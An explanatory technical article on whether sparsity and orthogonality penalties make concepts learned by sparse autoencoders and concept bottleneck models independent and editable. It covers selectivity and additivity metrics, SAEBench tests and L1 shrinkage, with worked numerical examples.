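# Sparsity and Orthogonality Penalties on Concept Activations: Do They Make Learned Concepts Independent and Editable?

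## Concepts, penalties and the meanings of independence

Researchers add sparsity and orthogonality penalties when training a neural network, or a tool for analysing one, to keep the network's concepts separate. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies these internals, try to describe the numbers in terms people recognise, such as a beard in a photograph, a bone spur in an X-ray or the past tense in a sentence. With a good description, someone could look up how strongly a concept is present, change it, and see the output change to match. In practice, concepts interfere with each other, and raising "necktie" may also raise "moustache". A sparsity penalty discourages many concepts from being active on the same input. An orthogonality penalty pushes the directions that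 represent different concepts inside the network towards right angles.

It takes experiments to find out whether either penalty produces concepts that can be edited one at a time. The answer is easy to misjudge, partly because people use the word "independent" for several different properties.

### Reading a concept and writing one

The list of numbers that a layer produces is its hidden state. A language model has one for every token (a word or a piece of a word), usually several thousand numbers long, and it helps to treat it as a vector $h$ in a space with that many dimensions. Single numbers in the list often respond to several unrelated things. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions instead. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the state as a weighted sum:

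$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each vector $d_i$ is a concept direction. Each number $a_i$ is a concept activation, which measures how strongly the model represents concept $i$ on this input.

A direction can be used to read a concept, by taking its dot product with the state to get a score, or to write the concept, by adding a multiple of the direction to the state. The same vector may not work well for both. Suppose the state has two dimensions, and the model represents concepts A and B along the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6. Reading A with (1, 0) returns A's activation plus 0.6 times B's. Reading it with (1, −0.75) returns A's activation exactly, because that vector's dot product with A's direction is 1 and with B's is 0. But adding (1, −0.75) to the state raises A's activation by about 1.56 and lowers B's by about 0.94, so this vector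 is a poor choice for changing A alone.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that the reading and writing vectors would coincide if the directions were perpendicular. It also found that, in trained dictionaries, the two vectors differed more as features overlapped more. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found a similar difference in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they knew what each concept added to the state. The weights of a linear classifier were better at separating images with the concept from those without it, but the difference between the two groups' average states more accurately matched the direction of what the concept had added.

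In language models, the best direction for detecting a concept can be much less effective for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a continuous range of directions, from a classifier-like probe to the difference of averages, on both tasks. The direction that best detected a concept was not the best at changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of averages did, at the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, it did about as well as the difference of averages, so the size of the loss depends on the concept. Anyone who reports that a penalty made "the concept directions" orthogonal therefore needs to specify whether those directions are for detecting concepts or for changing them.

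### Labelled concepts and discovered features

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for deep networks: resize one layer so that it has exactly one unit per labelled concept, and force the whole prediction through that layer,

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g(x)$ is the list of concept activations, and $f$ maps that list to the final prediction $\hat{y}$. One term of the training loss trains each activation to match the human label for its concept, and another trains $\hat{y}$ to match the right answer. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the output was an arthritis severity grade. To edit a concept, a user overwrites its entry in $g(x)$ and runs $f$ again, so a radiologist who recognises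 a supposed bone spur as an artefact can correct it by hand.

The bottleneck model lost little accuracy. On the X-rays, it had slightly lower error than an ordinary network when its two parts were trained together. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 labelled attributes, it got 19.9% of photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. However, Koh and colleagues say that edits are meaningful only as far as the predicted concepts match the true ones, which one can estimate from concept accuracy on held-out data.

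A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the hidden states of an existing model, and its task is to reconstruct each state by way of a much longer list that is mostly zeros:

$$z = \sigma(Eh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c.$$

The matrix $E$ is the encoder, $D$ is the decoder, and $b$ and $c$ are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, meaning a unit that may or may not match a human concept, and the corresponding column of $D$ is that feature's direction. The columns together form the dictionary. One SAE fine-tuned in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) had 65,536 features, of which 20 could be active at a time.

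This design separates reading from writing. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature as reading from the hidden state through its part of the encoder and writing into it through its column of the decoder. Setting a feature's activation $z_i$ to zero amounts to subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the state, where $d_i$ is the decoder column. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is never perfect, so careful experimenters add the leftover error back after an edit to avoid mistaking damage from the reconstruction for an effect of the edit.

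### Why directions overlap, and what the penalties are for

A space with $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, and large models appear to represent many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied how a network could do this through superposition, which packs more features than dimensions into a space along partly overlapping directions. This works because few features are active at any moment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with five directions in a plane, spaced 72° apart. When the first feature and one of its neighbours are both active at strength 1, reading along the first direction returns 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. Switching the neighbour on or off therefore changes the first reading by 0.31 even though the first feature stays the same, an effect called interference.

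The harm from overlap between concept directions depends on which features are active together. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane at 120° to each other. If only one feature is active, the other two get negative readings, and a decoder that discards negative values recovers the input exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this state from one with no active features.

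A sparsity penalty is meant to make a small number of features account for each input. If 20 features out of 65,536 account for a hidden state, a person can inspect all 20 and hope that each has a meaning. The penalty acts on activations and does not directly constrain the angles between feature directions.

An orthogonality penalty concerns independence under editing. Miller and colleagues want to be able to manipulate one feature without substantially altering the effects of the others. If concept A's direction has no component along B's, adding A does not change the reading along B's direction. When the dictionary has more entries than the state has dimensions, the directions cannot all be orthogonal to each other, so the penalty can only push them closer to orthogonality. A third kind of penalty, decorrelation, is sometimes grouped with orthogonality penalties. It pushes the activations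 of different concepts towards zero correlation across inputs but does not constrain their directions.

### Four properties that go by the name of independence

| Property | What it means for concepts A and B | What one needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | The two directions have a dot product of zero | The directions alone |
| Uncorrelated activations | Across inputs, A's activation has no linear relation to B's | Activations on many inputs |
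| Selective edits | An edit to A changes A and leaves B as it was | An edit to A, with both concepts measured |
| Additive edits | Editing A and B together has the sum of their separate effects | Runs with no edit, each edit alone, and both |

Activations along orthogonal concept directions can still be correlated, and therefore dependent. Yet papers often infer the other rows from the first. For instance, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) takes a cosine near 0 between two concept directions to suggest "orthogonality and independence".

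Two concepts can have perpendicular directions and still have correlated activations. Suppose a model represents "beard" along (1, 0) and "necktie" along (0, 1), each with activation 1 if present and 0 if absent. Of 100 photographs of faces, 40 show both, 40 show neither, 10 show only a beard and 10 show only a necktie. Half the photographs show a beard and half show a necktie, so the correlation between the two activations is (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.25 = 0.6. A face with a beard has an 80% chance of also having a necktie. Rotating the directions would not change the correlation, because it comes from how often beards and neckties appear together in the photographs.

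The same example shows how correlation can distort the estimated directions. Photographs with a beard have an average state of (1, 0.8), and those without have (0, 0.2). The difference, (1, 0.6), is the estimated direction for "beard", and by symmetry the estimate for "necktie" is (0.6, 1). These two vectors have a cosine of 0.88, so concepts that the model stores at right angles look nearly parallel, and adding one unit of "beard" along the estimated direction also adds 0.6 units of "necktie". Erogullari and colleagues estimated directions in essentially this way on a large set of celebrity photographs and found that concepts that occur together got similar directions. The cosines alone don't show how much of that similarity comes from the network and how much from the choice of photographs.

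Concepts with unrelated activations don't necessarily have orthogonal directions, either. In the earlier example with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activations of A and B could be unrelated across inputs, and the directions would still overlap at 0.6. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) therefore measures interference between two features as the product of how much their directions overlap, how often both are active, and how strong they are when both are active. Two features that overlap heavily but never occur together score zero. This is a sensible measure for ordinary inputs, but a low score is less reassuring for someone making edits, because an edit can activate a pair of features that never occurred together in the data.

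Geometry and correlation are logically separate, but training tends to link them. In the small networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, features that rarely occurred together tended to have opposite directions, and correlated features sometimes merged into one. Prieto and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that a network can arrange correlated features so that their overlap reinforces the signal. A penalty that forces right angles may therefore work against an arrangement that was useful to the network.

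Perpendicular directions don't guarantee selective edits either. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) gives an approximation for small edits. Add $\alpha d$ to the hidden state, where $d$ is the direction of the edited feature, and the activation $\phi_j$ of some other feature $j$ further along in the network changes by about

$$\alpha \, \nabla \phi_j(h) \cdot d.$$

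The gradient $\nabla \phi_j(h)$ is the direction in which feature $j$ is most sensitive to the state. It plays the part of a reading direction, and it can vary from one input to the next. What protects feature $j$ is a right angle between this gradient and $d$. A right angle between the two features' writing directions is a different condition, and one can hold without the other. In the example with an overlap of 0.6, a reader who uses (0, 1.25) gets B's activation exactly, and an edit along (1, 0) doesn't disturb that reading at all. (This escape works because there are only as many concepts as dimensions. In superposition, no set of linear readers can be perpendicular to everything it should ignore.)

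The difference between the last two rows of the table is clearest in experiments. Suppose an edit to A raises A by 2 and B by 1, an edit to B does the reverse, and both together raise each by 3. The edits are perfectly additive, but neither is selective. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found nearly this pattern in two small language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For pairs of SAE features, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 (1 would be perfect). But single edits often changed several concepts unrelated to the target. The researchers suggest that methods which optimise for orthogonal features may not be recovering independent mechanisms. This remains a conjecture in their work, because none of the SAEs they tested had an explicit orthogonality penalty.

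### What makes a concept editable

For practical purposes, a concept is editable if changing its activation changes that concept in the output, leaves other concepts unchanged, and has an effect of predictable size.

The first demand is often harder to meet than it sounds. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that were present in the hidden state but not aligned with the model's output. Editing them had an effect only at late layers. Edits work much better when a feature aligns with particular output words. Liu and Deng used the decoder weights to find such features and set them to zero one at a time. This changed the score of the feature's associated word more than removing a comparison feature of matched size did in 88–100% of cases, depending on the layer.

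Testing the second demand requires a list of the other concepts, and no list is complete. Sadeghi and Becker instead measure how much an edit changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences, then compare directions at edit strengths that change those predictions equally, so that no direction scores better merely because its edit is stronger. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out unequal damage on the text that matters for the task. For example, an edit to "beard" could have little effect on encyclopedia sentences and still shift "necktie" every time.

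The effect of an edit is easy to forecast in a bottleneck model with a linear final stage. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, for example, overwriting one attribute changes each species' score by a known weight times the size of the change. This rule doesn't apply to their X-ray model, which has a three-layer network after the bottleneck. The effects of edits to a language model's hidden state are even harder to forecast, because several studies cited in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that one fixed strength can be too weak on some inputs and too strong on others.

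*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures how directly a concept lines up with the output before any edit. Across 24 concept families, in each of five models, this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect that steering achieved. It helps in choosing which concepts to edit, but it doesn't predict the effect of a particular edit on a particular input. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that side effects are systematic but highly asymmetric. How far an affected behaviour shifts depends mostly on that behaviour, while whether it rises or falls depends on which behaviour is being steered as well. The angle between two directions is the same in either order, so angles alone can't explain this asymmetry.

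## Testing whether an edit changes one concept and leaves the others alone

The same test, editing each concept in turn and measuring every concept in the output, works with any penalty or none. It is best to settle the test's details before choosing a penalty, because scores computed without edits can differ greatly from the test's results.

### The edit-effect table

The results fit in a table with one row per edit and one column per measured concept. Each cell holds the change that the edit causes in that concept, compared with an unedited run on the same inputs. Suppose a researcher raises three concepts, one at a time, in a model that generates faces, and a classifier measures all three in the resulting pictures:

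| Edit | Change in beard | Change in necktie | Change in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise beard | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Raise necktie | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Raise glasses | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

These numbers are changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a concept with probability $p$. A rise of 2 takes a concept from 50% to 88%. Log-odds measure an edit's effect better than probabilities do, because the probability of a concept already at 98% can rise only slightly, however strong the edit.

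An ideal table would have large numbers on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Mueller and colleagues use two ratios to measure how close a real table comes. Write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the change in concept $j$ when someone edits concept $i$. Then

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{ji}|}.$$

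Selectivity compares the numbers along a row, and concept independence compares the numbers down a column. Raising beard has a selectivity of 2.0 / (1.5 + 1.0) = 0.8, so its side effects add up to more than its intended effect. Raising glasses has a selectivity of 1.8 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 6. But the independence of glasses is only 1.8 / (1.0 + 0.3) ≈ 1.4, because raising beard also adds glasses. The model therefore suits someone who wants to edit glasses, but not someone who wants to edit beards without changing glasses.

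Additivity concerns pairs of edits. Two edits $i$ and $k$ are additive if, for every measured concept $j$,

$$\Delta_{(i \text{ and } k),\, j} = \Delta_{ij} + \Delta_{kj}.$$

In the example, raising beard and necktie together should change beard by 3.2, necktie by 3.0 and glasses by 1.3. If a run with both edits produces exactly those changes, the edits are additive, even though neither has a selectivity above 1.

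Additivity is still useful because it lets one predict the effects of combined edits without running them. If effects also scale with the strength of the edit, including negative strengths, one could cancel a side effect. For example, raising beard while lowering necktie by the same amount would leave necktie unchanged, but it would also cut the rise in beard from 2.0 to 0.8 and still raise glasses by 0.7.

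Neither ratio has an upper limit, and both depend on how many concepts the table covers. An edit that changes its target by 2.0 and every other concept by 0.2 has a selectivity of 5 with two other concepts in the table, and 0.5 with twenty. Scores are therefore comparable only between tables with the same columns. Mueller and colleagues also leave alternative values of the edited concept out of the sums, because an edit that raises positive sentiment should lower negative sentiment.

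### Four known concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues ran the test on sentences whose concepts they knew. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. To find out whether correlated data would make the concepts harder to separate, they oversampled positive science sentences until the positive and science labels had a chosen correlation, up to 1.0.

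They then trained several kinds of SAE on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two openly available language models with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. The kinds differ in how they keep activations sparse:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative activations to zero and has a training penalty on the sum of the rest.
- A Top-K SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets all others to zero.
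- SpADE activates features according to how close the hidden state lies to each of a set of learned points.
- A sparse shift autoencoder trains on the difference between the hidden states of two sentences, under a limit on the total size of its activations.

For comparison, the researchers included SAEs that other groups had trained on ordinary text, an untrained SAE, the raw hidden states, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the labels.

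Before making any edits, they scored how well the features separated the concepts. They used the mean correlation coefficient, which finds the feature whose activation correlates best with each concept and averages those correlations. Probes scored highest by a wide margin until the correlation between sentiment and domain reached 0.9. The sparse shift and Top-K versions scored highest among the SAEs. Scores for probes and SpADE stayed level up to a correlation of 0.5 in the training data, while scores for the sparse shift autoencoders stayed level up to 1.0.

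Four more scores measure different aspects of how "separated" the concepts are. Disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of a feature's importance across concepts, so it is near 1 when a feature helps to predict only one concept. Completeness applies the same formula to a concept's importance across features, so it is near 1 when only one feature helps to predict the concept. Informativeness measures how accurately a classifier can recover the concepts from the features, and explicitness measures how easily it can do so. Every kind of SAE scored high on all but completeness. Most features responded to only one concept, but a concept usually involved many features, and a classifier's performance generally levelled off only once it used about ten of them.

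The researchers expected selective edits because of these scores. They thought any failed edit would barely change its target, because one feature might be too small a part of a concept.

For each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. A linear classifier on the model's final layer then measured all the concepts. Edits did raise their targets, but they also changed many unrelated concepts. The average scores were:

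| SAE | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

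These averages look worse than they are, because each denominator sums over the seven to nine values of the other three concepts. A selectivity of 0.25 means the target changed about twice as much as the average unrelated value, and 0.84 means roughly six to eight times as much. Some concepts scored much higher than the average. The most selective single edit scored 1.29, and the highest independence was 1.67.

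Correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity. With Top-K, as the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma.

Top-K SAEs beat ReLU SAEs on both scores in every condition, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. The Top-K SAEs were much sparser, with less than 3% of their features active on a typical input, compared with about half for the ReLU SAEs. The two also differ in design and in how well they reconstruct the hidden state: on Gemma, the Top-K SAEs captured about 78% of its variance, and the ReLU SAEs about 99%. The sparse shift autoencoders had over 90% of their activations at zero and were still mostly less selective than Top-K, but they worked at the final layer instead of a middle one, so that comparison doesn't isolate sparsity either.

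To test additivity, the researchers edited pairs of features at five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The edits did not interact even when the training data was strongly correlated, though the researchers had expected them to. The $R^2$ between predicted and actual effects rounded to 1.00 in 20 of the 24 combinations of SAE, correlation, model and target concept.

Two edits at the same layer add exactly at that layer, because each adds a vector to the hidden state. Only the layers between the edit and the measurement can make them interact. For the sparse shift autoencoders, the near-perfect additivity was almost guaranteed, because the edit and the linear classifier were both at the final layer, with little or nothing between them. For the other SAEs, it shows that the later layers responded almost linearly to these edits.

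### Why well-separated features gave unselective edits

The separation scores depend only on how features respond to inputs, not on the decoder, which determines what an edit adds to the hidden state, or on the layers that process the edited state. Such scores can therefore miss problems that affect edits. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that each feature was paired with another feature's direction. A classifier using the five most relevant features stayed at 86% accuracy, while scores on three tests that involve edits collapsed.

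Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a related gap between features that detect a concept and features that control it. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2, in its 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. For each feature they listed the 20 words that its decoder direction promotes most when one applies the model's output matrix to it directly. They then computed two scores:

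- The input score is the share of the words that activate the feature most strongly that also appear in this list.
- The output score comes from an edit. The researchers amplified the feature while the model read a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured how probable the best-ranked word from the list became.

Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. At medium strength it had no visible effect on the text, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". With this feature at a suitable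 strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Removing features with low output scores made steering more effective. The average number of listed words per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 without a filter to 1.1–1.4 with a strict one. This measure is somewhat circular because it uses the same word list as the filter. A better check is AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores whether the text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. The filter raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

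Filtering raised the score 1.9-fold at one layer and 1.2-fold at the other, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs. They describe the gain as two- to threefold because they compare against the lower scores that AxBench's creators had reported for SAEs, 0.191 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several methods and tasks, that the features whose activations best matched a behaviour were not the best for steering it.

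However, choosing the wrong features doesn't fully explain the unselective edits. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen by gradient, which measures how strongly each feature influenced the classifier's score for the concept. The effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. This makes sense, since choosing by gradient favors features with a large effect on the target, regardless of their effects on anything else. Arad and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, because they measured whether the intended concept appeared and whether the text was fluent, but not whether a set of other concepts changed.

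The measuring classifier is probably not the cause, since on unedited sentences it was accurate for its own concept and at chance on the others. But it may be less reliable on hidden states where a feature is at five times its normal maximum, because its training data included no such states.

The experiment doesn't test the researchers' suggestion that optimising for orthogonality may miss independent mechanisms, because their SAEs were trained only for reconstruction and sparsity.

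### Three benchmark tests

Much of the evidence on SAEs comes from standard benchmarks instead of a full edit-effect table. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled a widely used suite and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. Four of its tests edit features. One checks whether edits can remove dangerous biology knowledge without harming other knowledge, and the other three measure how well edits separate labelled concepts.

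**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Take short biographies of professors and nurses, and train a linear classifier to tell the professions apart using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier will rely partly on gender. Next, find the features most relevant to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

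$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the balanced set, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ belongs to a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased classifier gets 60%, the ideal one 95%, and removing the gender features brings the biased one up to 81%, the score is 21/35 = 0.6. A high score requires features that carry gender without also carrying profession.

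**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** does not require correlated labels. It uses a separate classifier trained for each of several professions, such as dentist, attorney and architect. To test "dentist", researchers set the features most relevant to it to zero, then subtract the other classifiers' average accuracy loss from the dentist classifier's loss. If the dentist classifier loses 25 percentage points and the others lose an average of 5, the result is 0.20. The TPP score is the average of these results over all the professions. This equals the average diagonal entry minus the average off-diagonal entry in an edit-effect table of accuracy losses.

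Both tests remove a concept, which is harder than adding one. Karvonen and colleagues point out that pushing a few features may be enough to change a model's behaviour even if the concept involves many more. Setting features to zero removes the concept only if all the features involved have been found. But neither test runs the rest of the language model. They measure what a classifier can still detect in the edited hidden state, and the classifier could stop detecting a concept without any change in what the model writes.

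**RAVEL** (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations to test how an edit changes the model's own answers. Given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", a model should answer "Europe". The experimenter replaces the values of the features thought to encode the continent with those from a sentence about Tokyo, and checks whether the answer becomes "Asia". The experimenter then makes the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". Experiments that swap one name for another inside a language model follow the same pattern.

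The cause score is the share of cases in which the edited attribute takes the new value. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. The overall score, called Disentangle, is the average of the two. If 70% of the continent answers change as intended and 80% of the other answers stay the same, Disentangle is 0.75. An edit that does nothing would get about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which average to about 0.5, so a score just above that is weak evidence of control.

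A perfect score may also be impossible. Huang and colleagues note that a model might not store two attributes separately. For example, if a model works out Paris's continent from its country, changing the country to Japan while keeping the continent as Europe would conflict with how the model works.

Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, later audited these tests. He repeated each one with five random seeds on a standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B, then calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores would have to be for a single run of each to separate them reliably. For RAVEL's overall score, the threshold was 0.004. For SCR with ten features removed, it was 0.031, against an average score of 0.174. TPP with ten features removed was too noisy for single-run comparisons, since the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.04 and the average score was only 0.025.

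Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 16,384 known directions, to check the scores against the truth. A perfect SAE got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more features removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP with ten features removed had essentially no correlation with how accurately an SAE recovered the directions. He recommends against using either test. His artificial data may not closely resemble a real language model, but on Gemma, too, both scores fell during training when he removed 500 features, as if training made the SAEs worse.

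RAVEL gives repeatable scores, but a good score doesn't show that training, or a penalty, gave individual features their own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose decoder directions stayed frozen at random values. They scored 0.57–0.62, which the paper treats as equivalent to fully trained SAEs. One possible reason is how RAVEL selects features. In SAEBench's version, a training procedure uses 7,000 examples to search the whole dictionary for a set of features that changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. With thousands of random directions to choose from, it may find a workable combination even if no single direction means anything. A good score therefore shows only that a selective edit exists somewhere in the dictionary.

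### Strength, baselines and what to measure

An edit can be selective at one strength and not at another. Shi and colleagues argue that an evaluation should measure how the target responds over a range of strengths, how the edit affects behaviour that should stay the same, and whether the model loses general capability. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for testing a range. As strength grows, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, while the probabilities of many other concepts change and then return to their original values. A single measurement at high strength could miss those side effects.

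If an edit is very strong, its effects can also become unrelated to the concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered language models with directions for mathematical concepts and measured 136 concepts in the resulting text. At moderate strength on neutral prompts, steering changed the target concept as intended for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger of two models, and for 36 in the smaller. But strongly subtracting a concept from texts about a narrower one raised the measurements of all 136 concepts, including the subtracted one. An experiment that only added concepts would have missed this increase.

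Copying activations from another input, as RAVEL does, can keep edits realistic because each feature takes a value that the model actually produces. For edits that add a chosen amount, it helps to compare two SAEs at strengths that change the target equally. For example, if raising the beard feature changes the beard concept by 2 and the necktie concept by 1 in an SAE trained without a penalty, and by 1 and 0.5 in an SAE trained with one, the penalty has halved both the side effect and the intended change, so selectivity hasn't improved.

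Experiments also differ in whether they add an SAE's reconstruction error back after an edit. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does so for SCR, and Mueller and colleagues did the same. Karvonen and colleagues do it for SCR and TPP but not for RAVEL, where adding the error back often lowered the overall score by about 0.02, probably because the error still contains some information about Paris, which interferes with replacing Paris with Tokyo. Either choice is defensible, but a comparison between two SAEs should use the same one for both, especially if a penalty has made one of them worse at reconstruction.

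The most important comparison is with an SAE or concept bottleneck model that has the same design and training data but no penalty. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs at different sparsity levels, because many benchmark scores vary strongly with L0. Otherwise, if an orthogonality penalty also changes L0, the effect of sparsity could be mistaken for an effect of orthogonality.

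The test also needs several training runs with different random seeds. When Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, a different variant came first for each seed on several of the scores, including SCR with ten features removed. The frozen-decoder result is a reason to include a random baseline too. Where labels exist, a supervised method gives an idea of what is achievable. In SAEBench's version of RAVEL, a method trained directly on the swap task scored 0.87, while Chanin's standard SAE scored about 0.71.

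Experimenters must also choose how to measure concepts. A linear probe takes little compute and scores every concept on every input, but a change in its score may not appear in the text. Shi and colleagues describe a study of medical images that fitted its probes on unedited data and kept them fixed as the edits grew stronger. With fixed probes, the experimenters could distinguish concepts they could steer selectively from those that were present but entangled and those that were not detectable. Retraining the probes after each edit would fit them to the edited data and hide the damage.

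Generated text is closer to what users care about. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares steered and unsteered responses and judges which one emphasizes each of several values more. The target effect is how often the steered response wins on the intended value, and spillover is its average win rate on the other values. If steering had no effect, both would be around 50%. The net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover, so a target effect of 80% with spillover of 65% gives 15 percentage points. A method with 80% on both would have a net effect of zero, although it would look successful if a paper reported only the target effect.

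Judging text takes more work and still covers only the concepts on the list. A longer list can change the result considerably. In the experiments with mathematical concepts, steering towards a broader concept in texts about a narrower one moved the intended concept, on average, more than its close relatives and much more than unrelated concepts. With only a handful of concepts in the table, the edit would have looked selective. Among all 136, however, the intended concept typically ranked between 17th and 48th for how much it moved.

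## Choosing how sparse concept activations should be

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to decide how many features may be active on one input. L0 is the average number of active features per input. It affects what the features mean and how many of them a person has to inspect.

### Rules that keep activations at zero

In principle, training could penalise the number of active features directly. But that number jumps by one when an activation rises above zero and otherwise stays constant, so it gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the activations:

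$$\text{loss} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to reconstruction error. The penalty also shrinks activations below their true strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this shrinkage with a single feature of true strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$. An activation of $z$ then has a squared error of $(1-z)^2$ and a penalty of $z$. Their sum is lowest at $z = 1/2$, so the activation is half the feature's true strength, even though $z = 1$ would reconstruct it perfectly. More generally, the penalty lowers each activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets any activation weaker than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

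Because of shrinkage, setting this feature to zero subtracts only 0.5 along its direction. If the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back, half of the concept remains in the hidden state.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' remedy, the gated SAE, uses one calculation to decide which features are active and another to estimate their strength, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. It needed about half as many active features as a standard SAE for similar reconstruction quality. Rescaling the activations after ordinary L1 training is a weaker fix because the penalty can also distort the feature directions, which rescaling doesn't correct.

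Other designs select activations by rank or by a threshold and leave the survivors at full size. The table compares them on two inputs with four features, assuming perpendicular directions:

| Rule | Activations on input 1 | Activations on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 |
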